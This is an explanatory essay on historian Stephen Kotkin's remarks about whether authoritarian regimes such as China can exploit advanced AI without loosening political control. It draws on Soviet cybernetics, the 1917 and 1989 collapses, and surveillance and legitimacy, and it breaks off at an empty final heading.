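# Stephen Kotkin on whether authoritarian regimes can exploit advanced AI

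## Who is Stephen Kotkin, and what has he said about AI and authoritarian states?

Stephen Kotkin is an American historian of the Soviet Union whose largest work is an unfinished three-volume biography of Joseph Stalin. He taught at Princeton University for 33 years and is now a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University. He broadly studies how dictatorships gain, keep and lose power. Since 2023 he has also occasionally commented on whether artificial intelligence will help the rulers of countries such as China, mostly in interviews on other subjects.

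Kotkin says technology may or may not work for authoritarian regimes, but that any success would not be permanent. He does not rule out that it could make a dictatorship's economy more productive and its surveillance much harder to escape. But he thinks it cannot give a regime political legitimacy, the belief among the people and those who serve the state that the regime has a right to rule. Without that belief, a government depends on officials, police and soldiers who may one day stop obeying. Kotkin gives no date for this and says it is very hard to predict.

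### The work behind the remarks

Kotkin entered the doctoral programme at Berkeley in 1981 to study French history, switched to the Habsburg Empire, and began learning the Russian alphabet only in his third year, as he told the economist Tyler Cowen in *Stephen Kotkin on Stalin, Power, and the Art of Biography*. His dissertation became *Magnetic Mountain* (1995), a study of Magnitogorsk, a steel town in the Urals whose plant the Soviets modelled on one in Gary, Indiana. Kotkin stayed in Magnitogorsk in 1987 and 1989, in a cottage built for foreign engineers, while the secret police watched him around the clock.

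Kotkin met the French philosopher Michel Foucault at Berkeley, and over lunch Foucault once wondered whether somebody might apply his theories to Stalinism. Kotkin did so, taking from Foucault an interest in how power works through daily life, as when a neighbour denounces a neighbour or an official who has never met Stalin asks himself what Stalin would want. In Kotkin's account, people under totalitarian rule use their own agency to destroy that agency. In his remarks on technology, too, the people who carry out orders matter more than the equipment they use.

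Kotkin's *Uncivil Society* (2009), with a contribution from the historian Jan T. Gross, is about the fall of the communist establishments in 1989. In *Kotkin on China*, Jordan Schneider summarized its thesis to Kotkin as saying that a communist regime can collapse on itself very fast, like a bank in a run, and that the common Western belief that dissidents brought these systems down is mistaken. Kotkin replied that "the main threat to Communism is Communism," though he admires the dissidents' courage.

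The "uncivil society" of the title is the establishment. Kotkin applied the idea to Iran in May 2026 on *Uncommon Knowledge*, a Hoover Institution interview programme. He thinks most of Iran's 90-odd million people hate their government but at least 10 million would fight for it. For many of those loyalists, he said, a place in the paramilitaries is the only way up in life. A regime in this sense is a whole section of society, so killing its leaders does not remove it.

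The Stalin biography is larger in scale. In Princeton University's *Kotkin crafts comprehensive portrait of Stalin's place in the world* (2015), Kotkin described its aim as a "total history of the whole Stalin phenomenon", from foreign policy and the planned economy to culture. *Paradoxes of Power*, on the years to 1928, came out in 2014, and *Waiting for Hitler*, which runs to 1941, in 2017. Kotkin was still completing the third volume, *Totalitarian Superpower*, in May 2026. He explained the title to Cowen by saying that the Soviet Union beat Nazi Germany because it was a better totalitarian state, but lost to the United States because it was a worse superpower. He finds "a certain resonance" with China today.

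Kotkin also directs the Hoover History Lab. The Hoover Institution says he devised a series of conferences where managers of sovereign wealth funds, pension funds and endowments hear from scholars and Silicon Valley figures. He holds a second fellowship at Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. According to the institute's biographical page, *Stephen Kotkin*, he consults on geopolitical risk for two companies. One is Conexus Financial, an Australian media firm that helps run the conferences.

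### What he means by an authoritarian regime and a Leninist system

In *The Weakness of the Strongmen*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Kotkin (2026) defines an authoritarian regime as a government with weak or almost no institutional limits on executive power. He keeps the definition loose on purpose. He recounts how the sociologist Juan Linz, who grew up partly in Franco's Spain, could not fit that regime into the two existing categories, democratic and totalitarian, and in 1963 proposed authoritarianism as a third. Linz spent decades trying to define the boundary between authoritarianism and totalitarianism and, in Kotkin's judgement, never managed it. Kotkin sets types aside and asks what parts an authoritarian regime needs to survive, and how an outsider might put pressure on each.

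A Leninist system is a narrower category, in which a single party keeps a monopoly on political power and places itself inside every other institution, including the ministries, the army, the schools and, in China, private companies. In *Stephen Kotkin — How Stalin became the most powerful dictator in history*, Kotkin told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it is hard to win an argument about whether China's leaders still believe in Marxism, because the evidence is contradictory and outsiders cannot see into the system. But he regards it as beyond dispute that the system is Leninist.

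Kotkin thinks a distinctive weakness of communist systems is that they cannot reform their politics only partway. If the party permits debate within its ranks, someone will say he would prefer a different party, and the leadership must then either crack down or lose its monopoly on power. His examples are Hungary in 1956, Czechoslovakia in 1968 and the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev. He says Chinese officials study the Soviet case in party school to avoid repeating it.

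Kotkin's account of why rulers turn to technology as a substitute for reform applies most directly to China, which has a Leninist ruling party. Present-day Russia and Iran are also authoritarian but have no such party. His point about legitimacy applies to all three countries.

### The statements, 2023 to 2026

Kotkin has no known essay or lecture devoted to AI. His known remarks on the subject are brief and scattered, and they concern states and their power. They do not address alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend.

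The earliest dates from March 2023, in Schneider's interview for the newsletter *ChinaTalk*. Kotkin was describing how Xi Jinping's party had begun to tame private business again without abolishing markets. The party, he said, decides which fields are too important to leave alone, the ones that Lenin called the "commanding heights" of the economy. He put education and the technology companies on the list because they shape what people think, and natural resources because they bring in cash and patronage. AI and biotechnology went on it as the makings of a "tech superpower". That is a single sentence in a long conversation, and it is about what the party wants to control. Whether control would pay off he did not say. (AI also came up as an insult: he praised a fellow historian for using archives where others prefer "generative AI–style riffing".)

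In November 2024 Cowen asked him why the Soviets of the 1960s were so taken with AI and cybernetics, the study of how machines and organisations use information to steer themselves, and whether this was foresight or a big mistake. Kotkin answered that cybernetics seemed to offer a way to rescue the planned economy, by collecting better information from the provinces and making better use of it at the centre. He said the scientists were world-class and had their own good reasons to be interested, while the politicians wanted to keep central control without losing productivity. Kotkin called this an "eternal fantasy" and said that the Chinese Communist Party has the same one today. The exchange lasts only a few minutes, but it contains the core of what he said at greater length the following year.

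Kotkin discusses the subject most fully in his July 2025 interview with Patel, which runs for more than two hours and is mostly about the tsars, Lenin and Stalin. Near the start, he described the modernisation dilemma, the problem of importing the technology and skills needed to compete with other states while keeping out the political ideas that come with them. He said that Tsarist Russia faced this dilemma over steel and engineers, and that China and Iran face it now over AI. Patel objected that nobody expects Germany to conquer France because French AI is worse. Kotkin agreed about France, where such a failure might bring down a government but the constitution would survive. He said an autocracy has no such protection, and that for its rulers the competition is "existential".

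Kotkin returned to the subject in the last twenty minutes, after Patel asked whether China resembles the Eastern bloc of the 1980s, which borrowed heavily in the hope of a technological miracle. Kotkin replied that the party is running out of options. It cannot open up politically. It can free the economy, but only until too many people have their own wealth, and if it then tightens control too far, it loses growth and jobs. That leaves technology, and Soviet leaders reasoned the same way about computers in the 1970s and 1980s. China's leaders also hope that surveillance will become so complete that the authorities can spot trouble before it happens.

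Kotkin understands the temptation but gives two reasons for doubting it. The first is that it failed last time, though he concedes that there are few cases and that a past failure does not prove that it would fail again. The second, which he emphasizes much more, is legitimacy. Patel objected that harsh crackdowns have often worked. Kotkin agreed that they do, until the people inside the repressive apparatus decide not to carry them out.

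In this answer, Kotkin mostly says "tech" where a reader in 2026 would expect "AI". He treats AI as the latest in a long series of technologies that includes tanks, aircraft and planning computers, and much of his case rests on that resemblance. He raised the possibility that technology could do for the party over the next 30 or 40 years what economic growth did over the last 30 or 40, but replied only that this had not happened yet and that "it's never permanent". His argument therefore allows for AI keeping a dictatorship in power until the 2060s.

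*The Weakness of the Strongmen*, in the January/February 2026 issue of *Foreign Affairs*, is his most careful recent account of how these regimes hold together, and it barely touches AI. It breaks authoritarian rule into five dimensions:

1. Repression: every such regime needs police and soldiers who can act against its own people, and the same forces have the means to overthrow the ruler.
2. Revenue: rulers prefer cash that does not depend on taxpayers' consent, above all from oil, gas and minerals, though China relies on taxes and on exports of manufactured goods.
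3. Stories: the regime tells its people about enemies at home and abroad and about a lost greatness that only the present ruler can restore.
4. Control over life chances: the state decides who gets a job, a flat, a school place or a passport, so that people serve it even when they detest it.
5. The international environment: the world order can feed a regime with markets and technology or wear it down by the example of freer and richer countries.

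Technology appears under all of these dimensions except the fourth. Regimes spend enormous sums on watching and censoring the internet, North Korea steals from foreign banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, and most dictatorships have needed to import their advanced technology from democracies. The essay's only reference to "tech authoritarianism" comes under the fourth dimension, where Kotkin writes that control over everyday life can strengthen a regime more than its police do, and that it needs no far-reaching technology. If he is right, better surveillance adds less to a dictator's strength than people usually suppose, since a state that can refuse a child a school place already has an easy way to pressure the parents. He does not consider whether AI might also take over administering permits and school places.

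In May 2026, Kotkin spoke on *Uncommon Knowledge* about open societies. He said the United States has to absorb social media and now "the AI revolution" as it once absorbed radio and television, and that it cannot do so by prohibition. He was "cautiously optimistic" that AI might help, because he saw it pushing people towards the political middle despite the fakery. He also said that Europe had missed the AI revolution. He counted China as an economic, military and innovation superpower, so his doubts about the Chinese system evidently do not extend to its engineers.

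In the same conversation, Kotkin said he "got it wrong in a big way" about technology in the Ukraine war. He had pressed for an armistice partly because he thought Ukraine was losing too many people, and he had not foreseen how far drones and driverless ground vehicles would cut its casualties by doing the work of soldiers.

The most recent item is a 51-minute conversation from October 2026 with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who created ImageNet, the image collection that helped start modern deep learning. AI is the main subject, but Kotkin is the interviewer. According to the Hoover Institution's *Fei-Fei Li on Curiosity, Audacity, and the Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, they discussed Li's education, her company's work on "world models", the role of curiosity in science, and how the United States can best prepare for AI.

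## Can a closed state develop and use advanced AI without loosening political control?

Kotkin thinks a closed state can acquire advanced technology, but only by repressing the people it needs to build and run it. China in late 2026 is an awkward case for this view. Its ruling party has not opened up politically, yet Chinese companies make the best open-weight models (AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). These models are only months behind the strongest American ones.

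### The modernisation dilemma

According to Kotkin, countries modernise because they fear each other. He told Patel that if a rival has steel ships, a state either builds its own or sees the rival's ships arrive on its shores, as Japan did with the Americans. Tsarist Russia therefore needed a modern military, which required steel, chemicals and arms factories, as well as workers to run them and engineers to design what they made. But workers who share a factory can also strike, and educated engineers might question whether Russia should have a tsar. The regime wanted their labour but not their involvement in politics, so it repressed people it needed "like oxygen".

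Stalin's schooling shows the drawbacks of restricting education to keep political control. The tsarist regime was afraid to allow a university in the Caucasus, so the highest education open to him there was a seminary, where he read banned books anyway.

*How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Gerovitch, 2015) describes how the Soviet press of the early 1950s denounced cybernetics as a capitalist pseudo-science while the military secretly built computers. The engineers had to say "storage" instead of "memory" and avoid the phrase "logical operations" in case it implied that machines could think. An improved version of one of their designs still became the fastest computer in Europe.

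Kotkin gives property rights and the separation of powers as examples of ideas that today's autocracies want to keep out. Language models bring in such ideas more directly than steel did, because they learn from text and much of that text is about politics. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese AI, told EIG (2024), a Washington think tank, that he and two co-authors had examined 26 Chinese language models. They found that the models were well behind American ones and that the need to control sensitive political content made them harder to deploy.

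Falling behind is so dangerous for an autocracy because anger at the ruler becomes anger at the system. In Russia, military defeat forced the tsars to make concessions at home. The regime freed the serfs after losing the Crimean War. In 1905, after defeat by Japan and amid strikes and peasant revolts, the tsar agreed to a kind of parliament, which he regretted almost at once. In Kotkin's French example, by contrast, only the government is at risk. The Fifth Republic remains in place even though China overtook France in the Global Innovation Index in 2025, according to Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025).

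The contrast is weaker in wartime. Kotkin points out that France went through more than a century of failed monarchies, empires and republics before reaching a stable constitution, and that the Vichy regime overthrew a republic under Nazi occupation.

His word "existential" is also hard to reconcile with what he told Schneider, that these regimes can fail at everything and stay in power as long as they deny people any political alternative. North Korea is poor and backward, and its ruling family is still in charge. China and Russia also have nuclear weapons, which the tsars did not, so a rival with better AI cannot simply use force against them. Perhaps the fairest reading is that falling behind weakens an autocracy but does not bring it down until people can see an alternative.

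### Loosening and crackdown

Kotkin concludes from Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Gorbachev that China's Communist Party cannot open up politically, but it can loosen the economy, as Lenin was the first to do. In 1921, with the country starving, Lenin's New Economic Policy legalised private markets while the Bolsheviks tightened political control. Stalin abolished those markets once the economy had stabilised. Kotkin regards the reforms that Deng Xiaoping began in the late 1970s as a version of the same policy, and he told Schneider that he had long been waiting for China's party to feel threatened by the results. He expects repeated cycles of "the opening and then the strangulation", because the party fears private wealth but cannot do without it.

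In China, officials' careers depend on growth and employment in their districts, so they need companies, while companies need officials for licences and credit. A businessman's friendship with an official can protect him for years and then ruin him when the official falls. Bequelin (2026), in *Shooting the Suns*, shows how fragile this arrangement is through the usual example of Jack Ma, the founder of the e-commerce company Alibaba. In 2020, Chinese authorities suspended the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and Ma then spent about five years out of public view.

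Although this cycle should discourage anyone from building a large technology company, a little-known Chinese company called DeepSeek released a language model in December 2024, about four years after the Ant suspension. Its reported performance was close to that of the leading American systems, and it cost much less to train. Bequelin also observes that the censors have never aimed for total control, partly because China could not have caught up scientifically without some openness. So the party has managed the dilemma by leaving gaps in its censorship, at least for the people whose work it needs.

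Kotkin's cycle concerns what the party does once a company becomes powerful, so none of this refutes it. DeepSeek's success is recent, and Jack Ma was successful for a long time before the party moved against him.

### The Soviet computer network

Kotkin cites the Soviet hope that computers could rescue the planned economy as a precedent for using technology as a substitute for reform. Soviet leaders tried some market incentives in 1965, which by his account failed, and the Prague Spring of 1968 then convinced them that reform could end the system. They were left with what he called "technological fantasies", which in his view also failed.

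But the Soviets never built the system that was supposed to do this. The most ambitious plan was OGAS, the All-State Automated System, which the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov promoted from 1963 until his death in 1982. Peters (2016), in *The Soviet Internet*, describes it as a network linking Moscow to tens of thousands of computer centres in factories, which would manage the whole economy's information in real time. Planners would still have no market prices, but according to CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet*, computer models would predict the balance of the economy in advance so that they could decide faster.

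On 1 October 1970, a year after the United States launched ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, Glushkov went to the Kremlin to ask the Politburo for money. It refused him the funding he needed, and the 1971 party congress endorsed only an expansion of local systems. His main opponents were the ministries, the Central Statistical Administration and the State Planning Committee. TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was* says the two agencies opposed him because they feared losing influence. Peters blames infighting between institutions. He rejects the idea that Soviet technology was too backward, because the military had working networks.

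What the Soviets did build made things worse. In the 1970s each ministry set up its own information system, incompatible with the others, and nobody changed who made the decisions. Gerovitch reports that about 4 billion documents a year circulated through the economy in the early 1970s and about 800 billion by the mid-1980s, or 3,000 for every citizen. A factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to produce an ordinary flat iron. Much of the data was also false, since lower officials wanted to look good. (In 1962 an adviser to President Kennedy, Arthur Schlesinger, had warned that by 1970 the Soviets might be running whole industries with "self-teaching computers".)

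So nobody found out whether a national network could have rescued the plan. Historians disagree about whether it ever had a chance. A reviewer of Peters's book in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) thinks Peters treats OGAS as a realistic path the Soviets failed to take, and objects that rivalry between institutions was "an inherent feature of the system". In an abstract reproduced in the P2P Foundation's *History of the Automated Systems for Managing the National Economy*, Kitova and Kitov deny that OGAS was a failure, citing its later influence on Russia's digital economy.

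If the reviewer is right, Kotkin's precedent supports his argument better than his short version of it suggests. OGAS could only have worked if the ministries had given up information and power, but the whole attraction of computers was that nobody would have to give up power.

Kotkin's comparison holds for the motive, which is to get the benefits of reform without its risks, but it is a poor guide to the result in China. Chinese companies compete in markets, so nobody is asking AI to replace prices. China also already has nationwide networks, and Bequelin describes a state that has become better at obtaining the data that commercial platforms collect.

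### Technology from democracies

Kotkin thinks authoritarian regimes need imported technology because they have "generally lagged" behind the leading democracies. His *Foreign Affairs* essay lists many democracies that willingly supplied it. The United States and Europe sold advanced technology to Stalin. Japan was one of China's main sources of technology and investment, and Apple pledged in 2016 to invest $275 billion in China over five years. The Soviet government eventually gave up on original computer designs and had its engineers clone Western machines.

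Kotkin calls access to Western markets and technology the greatest leverage that democracies had over these regimes, and says they "essentially squandered" it. The United States gave China normal trading terms in 1980 and Russia in 1992, and both later joined the World Trade Organization without meeting all its conditions. Western governments expected trade to soften the regimes, as it seemed to have done in South Korea and Taiwan. He thinks those two were rare exceptions that everyone mistook for the rule.

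This part of his argument counts against another part. If political ideas reliably came in with foreign technology, four decades of trade should have loosened the Chinese system, and by his own account they did not. Kotkin would probably answer that only the party's constant effort prevented it. He told Schneider that values sometimes "ride along with the technology", and that Xi is right to worry about it. That is plausible, but it means that a rich and well-organised state can apparently manage the dilemma through continuing effort.

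Some leverage remains, mostly in chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced semiconductors to China. Bequelin reports that many Chinese people took DeepSeek's model as proof that the policy had failed, but he also lists a lack of computing capacity and of the best chips among the things still holding China back.

Kotkin concedes that authoritarian regimes have used technology borrowed from free societies very effectively abroad. He writes that it gave them new ways to meddle in democracies and sometimes destabilise them. His examples include disinformation, stolen personnel files, and malware in electrical and water systems. He also wrote that the Chinese Communist Party controlled the algorithm of TikTok, a main source of news for nearly half of Americans under 30. North Korea, which once counterfeited $100 bills, found that hacking was a better business.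 These gains did not require the regimes to invent the underlying technology or loosen political control at home.

### Inventing, copying and using AI

Kotkin's claim about lagging does not distinguish between inventing a technology, copying it, and using it widely, though a country can be better at one of these than another.

Kotkin counts China as an innovation superpower, unlike the people who, the political scientist Jennifer Lind recalls in Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Rise of Smart Authoritarianism in China*, kept telling her that an authoritarian China could not possibly innovate. His weaker claim, that such regimes lag, is still true of the most capable AI models. But a lag of months is small compared with the Soviet Union's, and it is unclear how much of it comes from dictatorship. Among the handicaps Bequelin lists, the difficulty of attracting foreign talent may be partly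 due to the political system, but the shortage of advanced chips owes much to American export controls.

His account fits copying best. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, September 2026). Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped narrow the gap. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), quoted an unnamed US official as saying that Washington sees it as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

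If the American official is right, Chinese AI depends on democracies much as Kotkin describes, and a company that only distils will have trouble overtaking the company it learns from. But distillation also eases the dilemma. Peter the Great needed naval officers and people with technical skills to build his navy. A company that distils a foreign model still needs good engineers of its own, but what it needs from abroad is mostly access to the model's answers, and it can filter out the political ones before training.

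Wide use may matter more than either. According to Schneider's summary, Ding argued in a 2023 paper that great powers gain most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through the economy, and that China was worse at this than at innovation. Sebastian Mallaby similarly argues in CFR's *The AI Trilemma* that the country that puts AI to work may win the present race, even if another builds the smartest model. China looks better at spreading AI than it did in 2023. Its minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that AI products had more than 500 million users in the country by June. This figure doesn't measure productivity, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that censorship keeps people from using AI.

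Kotkin's argument covers copying well and invention partly. On wide use he has mainly the Soviet ministries, which had computers and wasted them.

Russia is also authoritarian by Kotkin's definition, but no Russian company is among the leaders in either closed or open-weight models, so regime type alone can't explain how well a country does at AI. Russia may not need to lead, though, because a Russian ministry can download a capable Chinese open-weight model. It doesn't have to rely on the partnership between authoritarian states, which Kotkin calls a fake because each state helps the others only when it suits itself.

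### Two arguments that China has the advantage

Dan Wang, a research fellow in Kotkin's Hoover History Lab, calls China an "engineering state" and the United States a "lawyerly society". In an October 2025 talk on his book, hosted by Kotkin, Wang said the United States was clearly ahead in AI, with China perhaps six to eight months behind, but he doubted that the lead would last (Hoover Institution, *Breakneck*, 2025). AI needs electricity, he argued, and China had about twice the American generating capacity and 33 nuclear plants under construction, while the United States was building none. Many of the top researchers at American labs had studied at Chinese universities and might go home. He also said Americans would use AI to "make better PowerPoints and file more lawsuits", while China would use it to make drones, munitions and electronics.

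Wang is critical of the party. He thinks about half of China's economy is dysfunctional and that engineers in power tend to treat people as building material. His main example is the one-child policy. A missile scientist who had written a book on cybernetics persuaded the leadership to adopt it. A closed state can put even a terrible technical idea to use very quickly and on an enormous scale.

Kotkin asked the audience for a question on DeepSeek. Nobody had one, but Wang gave his views anyway, and Kotkin closed the event without responding to them. Earlier in the discussion, Kotkin had described the intense competition between Chinese companies as "a sort of pluralism". He had also said he could live in a world where each side gets a technology a day after the other, because what worries him is war.

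Kotkin's remark about pluralism deserves more attention than he gave it. If companies can compete fiercely while the party keeps its monopoly on political power, a Leninist system can gain some of the benefits of openness without opening up politically.

Nathan Gardels, the editor of *Noema*, goes further than Wang, although he is writing about a different ability. In *Why China Will Rule AI* (2026), he argues that open societies are at a disadvantage in controlling AI. In the United States, scientists and popes issue warnings, legislators are slow, companies that ask for regulation look self-interested, and no institution has the authority to impose a decision. In China, he writes, the party will put down any threat to its rule, including one from AI, and power is "nearly impossible ever to lose".

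Kotkin's work is a case against assuming that a closed state can keep political control. Soviet power also looked impossible to lose, but the party lost it within a few years. Gardels is right that Beijing can give orders that Washington cannot, but the Soviet leadership could give orders too, and it could not get its own ministries to share their data. Gardels's main evidence of control is Chen's article, which lists the dangers that worry the security ministry: deepfakes and political rumours, automated hacking, and foreign espionage. The article shows that the party takes AI seriously, but it is weaker evidence that the party has AI under control. In *China’s Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, Gardels calls it a paradox that a closed society is winning over the world with open models. Those models extend China's influence, but once someone abroad has downloaded one, the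 party has no say in what they do with it.

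## Why does Kotkin think surveillance cannot make a dictatorship permanent?

Gardels thinks the Chinese party's power is nearly impossible to lose, and better surveillance would seem to make that truer. Kotkin's reason for doubting it is that a regime which sees everything still needs somebody to make the arrests. He put the argument to Patel informally, at the end of their interview. In steps, it is roughly this:

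1. A regime that rules by force needs people to carry out its orders.
2. Those people come from the society they repress.
3. They obey only while they accept the regime or expect everyone else to go on obeying.
4. Technology cannot make them accept it.
5. So a regime that has lost their acceptance can lose control suddenly, however good its surveillance.

Kotkin said the repressive apparatus "is not a machine. It's not AI." Lian (2026) similarly argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance, but the people who enforce their rule can still shirk or disobey. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Truex quotes an opposing view from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who argues that AI could free autocracies from this limit.

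### Petrograd in 1917

Kotkin's main example is the fall of the tsar. The tsarist secret police was small and mostly watched intellectuals. It opened their letters, infiltrated their groups and summarized Lenin's tracts, a job Kotkin says AI would do now. It could not control a crowd, so the regime used the army for that, and most of the soldiers were peasants.

In 1917 workers in the capital, including many women, went on strike and marched for bread. The regime ordered elite units to shoot them. Peasants might not be expected to care much about city workers, but many of these workers had recently been peasants themselves. Some still went home for the harvest, to the same villages the soldiers came from. The soldiers decided not to shoot. (Some troops did fire on the crowds before the garrison mutinied. Kotkin leaves this out, but it fits his view that obedience can end very quickly.)

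In a political defection, officials, police or soldiers refuse to carry out the regime's orders. Kotkin says this can happen anywhere in the chain of command, since a ruler's order passes through many subordinates before it reaches a soldier.

A shared background isn't enough to cause it, though. The tsar's government had put down the revolution of 1905, also with a largely peasant army. Under Stalin, a young activist called Lev Kopelev, who later became a dissident, helped to enforce collectivisation in his native village. Kotkin's explanation is that people like Kopelev believed they were ending war and exploitation. Material interest matters too. In Bavaria after the First World War, peasants who already had land helped to crush a leftist revolt, whereas Russian peasants wanted land that the tsar had refused them. So the argument depends much more on whether enforcers accept the regime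 than on where they grew up.

### The political bank run

Kotkin thinks a regime can fail the way a bank does in a run. A bank can look solid until depositors suspect that it can't pay them back. They then all rush to withdraw their money before it is gone, and the bank fails. Similarly, a soldier who refuses an order alone is in serious trouble, but if he expects his whole regiment to refuse, obeying may be more dangerous.

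The comparison to a bank run suggests that a regime's survival depends on what its officials expect of each other, as well as on its legitimacy. A sound bank can fail in a panic, and an insolvent one can stay open for years if there is no run. Similarly, a regime that its own officials despise can last as long as each of them expects the others to obey. Illegitimacy makes a run more likely, but nobody can predict from it when the run will happen.

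Kotkin and Gross, in *Uncivil Society*, find such runs in 1989. At the start of that year, the Czechoslovak security service estimated that the country had no more than 500 active dissidents, with a core of about 60. On 28 October, some 10,000 people gathered on Wenceslas Square in Prague. On 19 November there were 200,000, and on 27 November about a million people joined a general strike. Kotkin and Gross say that dissidents neither inspired nor led these protests. If so, even an accurate list of the regime's opponents would have been of little use, because most of the people who brought it down were not yet on the list.

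The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had files on a third of the population. *Out of the Ice* (Dublin Review of Books, 2009), a review of the book, describes how the weekly demonstrations in Leipzig grew from just over 1,000 people in September to 70,000 in the second week of October. Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, announced that he would deploy his special troops. The troops were there, but nobody sent them in. The reviewer suspects that some people in the security apparatus were hedging their bets.

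The same reviewer thinks Kotkin dismisses the opposition too easily, since small movements can grow very fast, as the one in Leipzig did. That seems right, but it is consistent with the bank-run idea, because a bank run also starts with a few people. Kotkin's own statement that East Germany collapsed "because the Soviet Union let it" is a bigger problem for him. East Germans did not need to think any worse of their government in 1989 than they had in 1979. Soviet tanks were no longer likely to rescue it, which is a change in expectations rather than legitimacy.

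### Why these regimes last

Kotkin also explains why defection is rare. Stalin offered to resign six times between 1923 and 1928, and each time the men around him begged him to stay. Within ten years he had killed nearly all of them. Kotkin says they never removed him partly because they thought nobody else could do what he did, and partly because of distrust.

Kotkin asks Patel to imagine that they are both Soviet functionaries. One tells the other that Stalin is wrecking the country and that they must get rid of him. The other agrees but can't tell whether Stalin sent the first man to test him, so he reports the man to be safe. He also knows that the police may be listening to his telephone, and that his driver and maid may be informers.

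Surveillance protects the ruler by keeping officials from finding out how many of their colleagues agree with them. It doesn't have to be accurate to do this, because officials only have to suspect that someone is listening. But it also keeps the ruler from finding out how many officials agree with one another. This may be why authoritarian regimes can look stable until just before they fall, though Kotkin does not draw the connection himself.

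In his *Foreign Affairs* essay, Kotkin says rulers also set their security agencies against each other by giving them overlapping responsibilities, and that officials sometimes sabotage their rivals because they expect the rivals to do the same to them. In Russia, the civilian security services persecute the military, which takes every chance for revenge. Because these forces could also turn on the ruler, presidential bodyguards are almost never part of the main security apparatus. Putin's bodyguard service is separate from the main successors to the KGB, as Stalin's was from the secret police of his day. The rivalry makes a joint plot harder, but it also leaves many armed people with grievances.

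The lack of any alternative also protects the regime. Soviet peasants hated collectivisation, but the only alternative they could picture was the return of the tsars. Kotkin told Schneider that this is also why Xi crushed Hong Kong's freedoms. It was hard to say how much one city threatened the mainland, but Hong Kong had protests and real elections on Chinese territory. He thinks Xi can tolerate losing a few points of growth much more easily than he can tolerate an example like that.

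Kotkin thinks the state's control over jobs, housing and schooling has fewer weaknesses than the other parts of authoritarian rule. This control, which in China includes residency permits, needs no advanced technology. Private employers and private housing can weaken it, but not reliably. When Xi deflated the property bubble, many people were left with huge debts and unfinished homes, which made them more dependent on the state.

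This applies to the enforcers too. Kotkin and Gross describe how communist officials in Eastern Europe jumped the queue for flats, used special hospitals, and could ask the party to erase a child's arrest record. An officer with all this to lose may obey an order without believing in the regime or thinking much about what his colleagues will do. The claim that enforcers obey only because they accept the regime or expect their colleagues to obey is therefore too strong. Dependence can keep them obedient for a long time, although it is a much weaker motive once they think the regime is about to fall.

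### Patel's objections

Patel asked whether a regime needs legitimacy at all. He said Stalin did not have strong growth in the 1920s and 1930s and simply repressed people harder, while the tsar had growth of about 2% and fell anyway. Kotkin replied, "They're dead, and their system is gone." This reply is weak because Stalin died in office and his system outlived him by almost four decades. If ending eventually counts as failure, nearly every government in history has failed.

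Kotkin gave a better answer a few minutes later, when he said that Stalin did have legitimacy for a time. Many people believed Stalin was building a new world, and Khrushchev revived that belief by blaming the terror on Stalin rather than the system. This explains how Stalin could stay in power without growth, and the tsar's case suggests that growth alone is not enough. But it also means that a dictatorship can have legitimacy for decades without elections, although Kotkin can still argue that this legitimacy wears out.

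Patel also objected that harsh crackdowns usually work, and Kotkin replied that they do until the enforcers stop. That describes Petrograd well. But Chinese soldiers did shoot protesters in Beijing in June 1989, and the party is still in power. No case could count against Kotkin's reply, because he could explain any regime's fall by saying its enforcers had stopped accepting it, and any regime's survival by saying they haven't stopped yet.

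Testing the claim would require measuring legitimacy in advance, especially among soldiers and police. Iran shows why. In July 2025 Kotkin told Patel that the regime had perhaps 20% support and was "on the precipice". In May 2026 he was still describing it as a regime that at least 10 million people would fight for. A hated government can apparently last a long time if its supporters include most of the people with guns.

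### Growth without a bargain

Kotkin describes the contract between the Chinese regime and its citizens this way: people who keep their doubts to themselves and profess loyalty in public might be left alone. He rejects the common claim that citizens gave up their freedom in exchange for rising living standards, because if growth stops, they can't take their rulers to court or make them leave, and the regime uses force against them. He adds that incomes and opportunities never rose for large parts of Chinese society.

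This seems to conflict with what he told Patel about technology taking over from growth. He did not dispute there that growth had legitimised the party's rule for decades, and he had also said that once growth stops, the party can no longer cite it to justify its rule.

The two positions are compatible if growth can win people's acceptance without giving them any rights. Someone might approve of a government that made him richer but have no way to punish it if growth stops. But if "bargain" only means that support depends on results, Kotkin more or less agrees. He mainly disagrees about what happens when results are bad. He thinks the regime then turns to force, and that this works as long as the police cooperate.

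### The Soviet collapse as a test

Kotkin's own latest account of the Soviet collapse is the hardest evidence to reconcile with his claim to Patel that legitimacy is "ultimately decisive". In *Soviet disunion*, Kotkin (2026) argues that political reform was "a choice, not a necessity" and that Soviet leaders could have muddled on with money from Siberian oil and gas. They reformed because they still believed in humane socialism. Once the system began to unravel, the elites found that they didn't need to save it, because they could stay in power in republics such as Ukraine and Kazakhstan and become the legal owners of state property they already controlled.

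In this version, officials gave up the Soviet system largely because they had better options. Without those options, the Soviet Union might have lasted many more years, even after losing its appeal. So illegitimacy leaves a regime with few defenders in a crisis, but something else has to cause the crisis.

The same essay suggests that China's officials have more reason to defend their system. Many party bosses have already turned state assets into private wealth under communist rule, and they would risk losing that wealth if the system collapsed. But Kotkin notes that Xi's constant purges undermine their loyalty.

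### What rulers know

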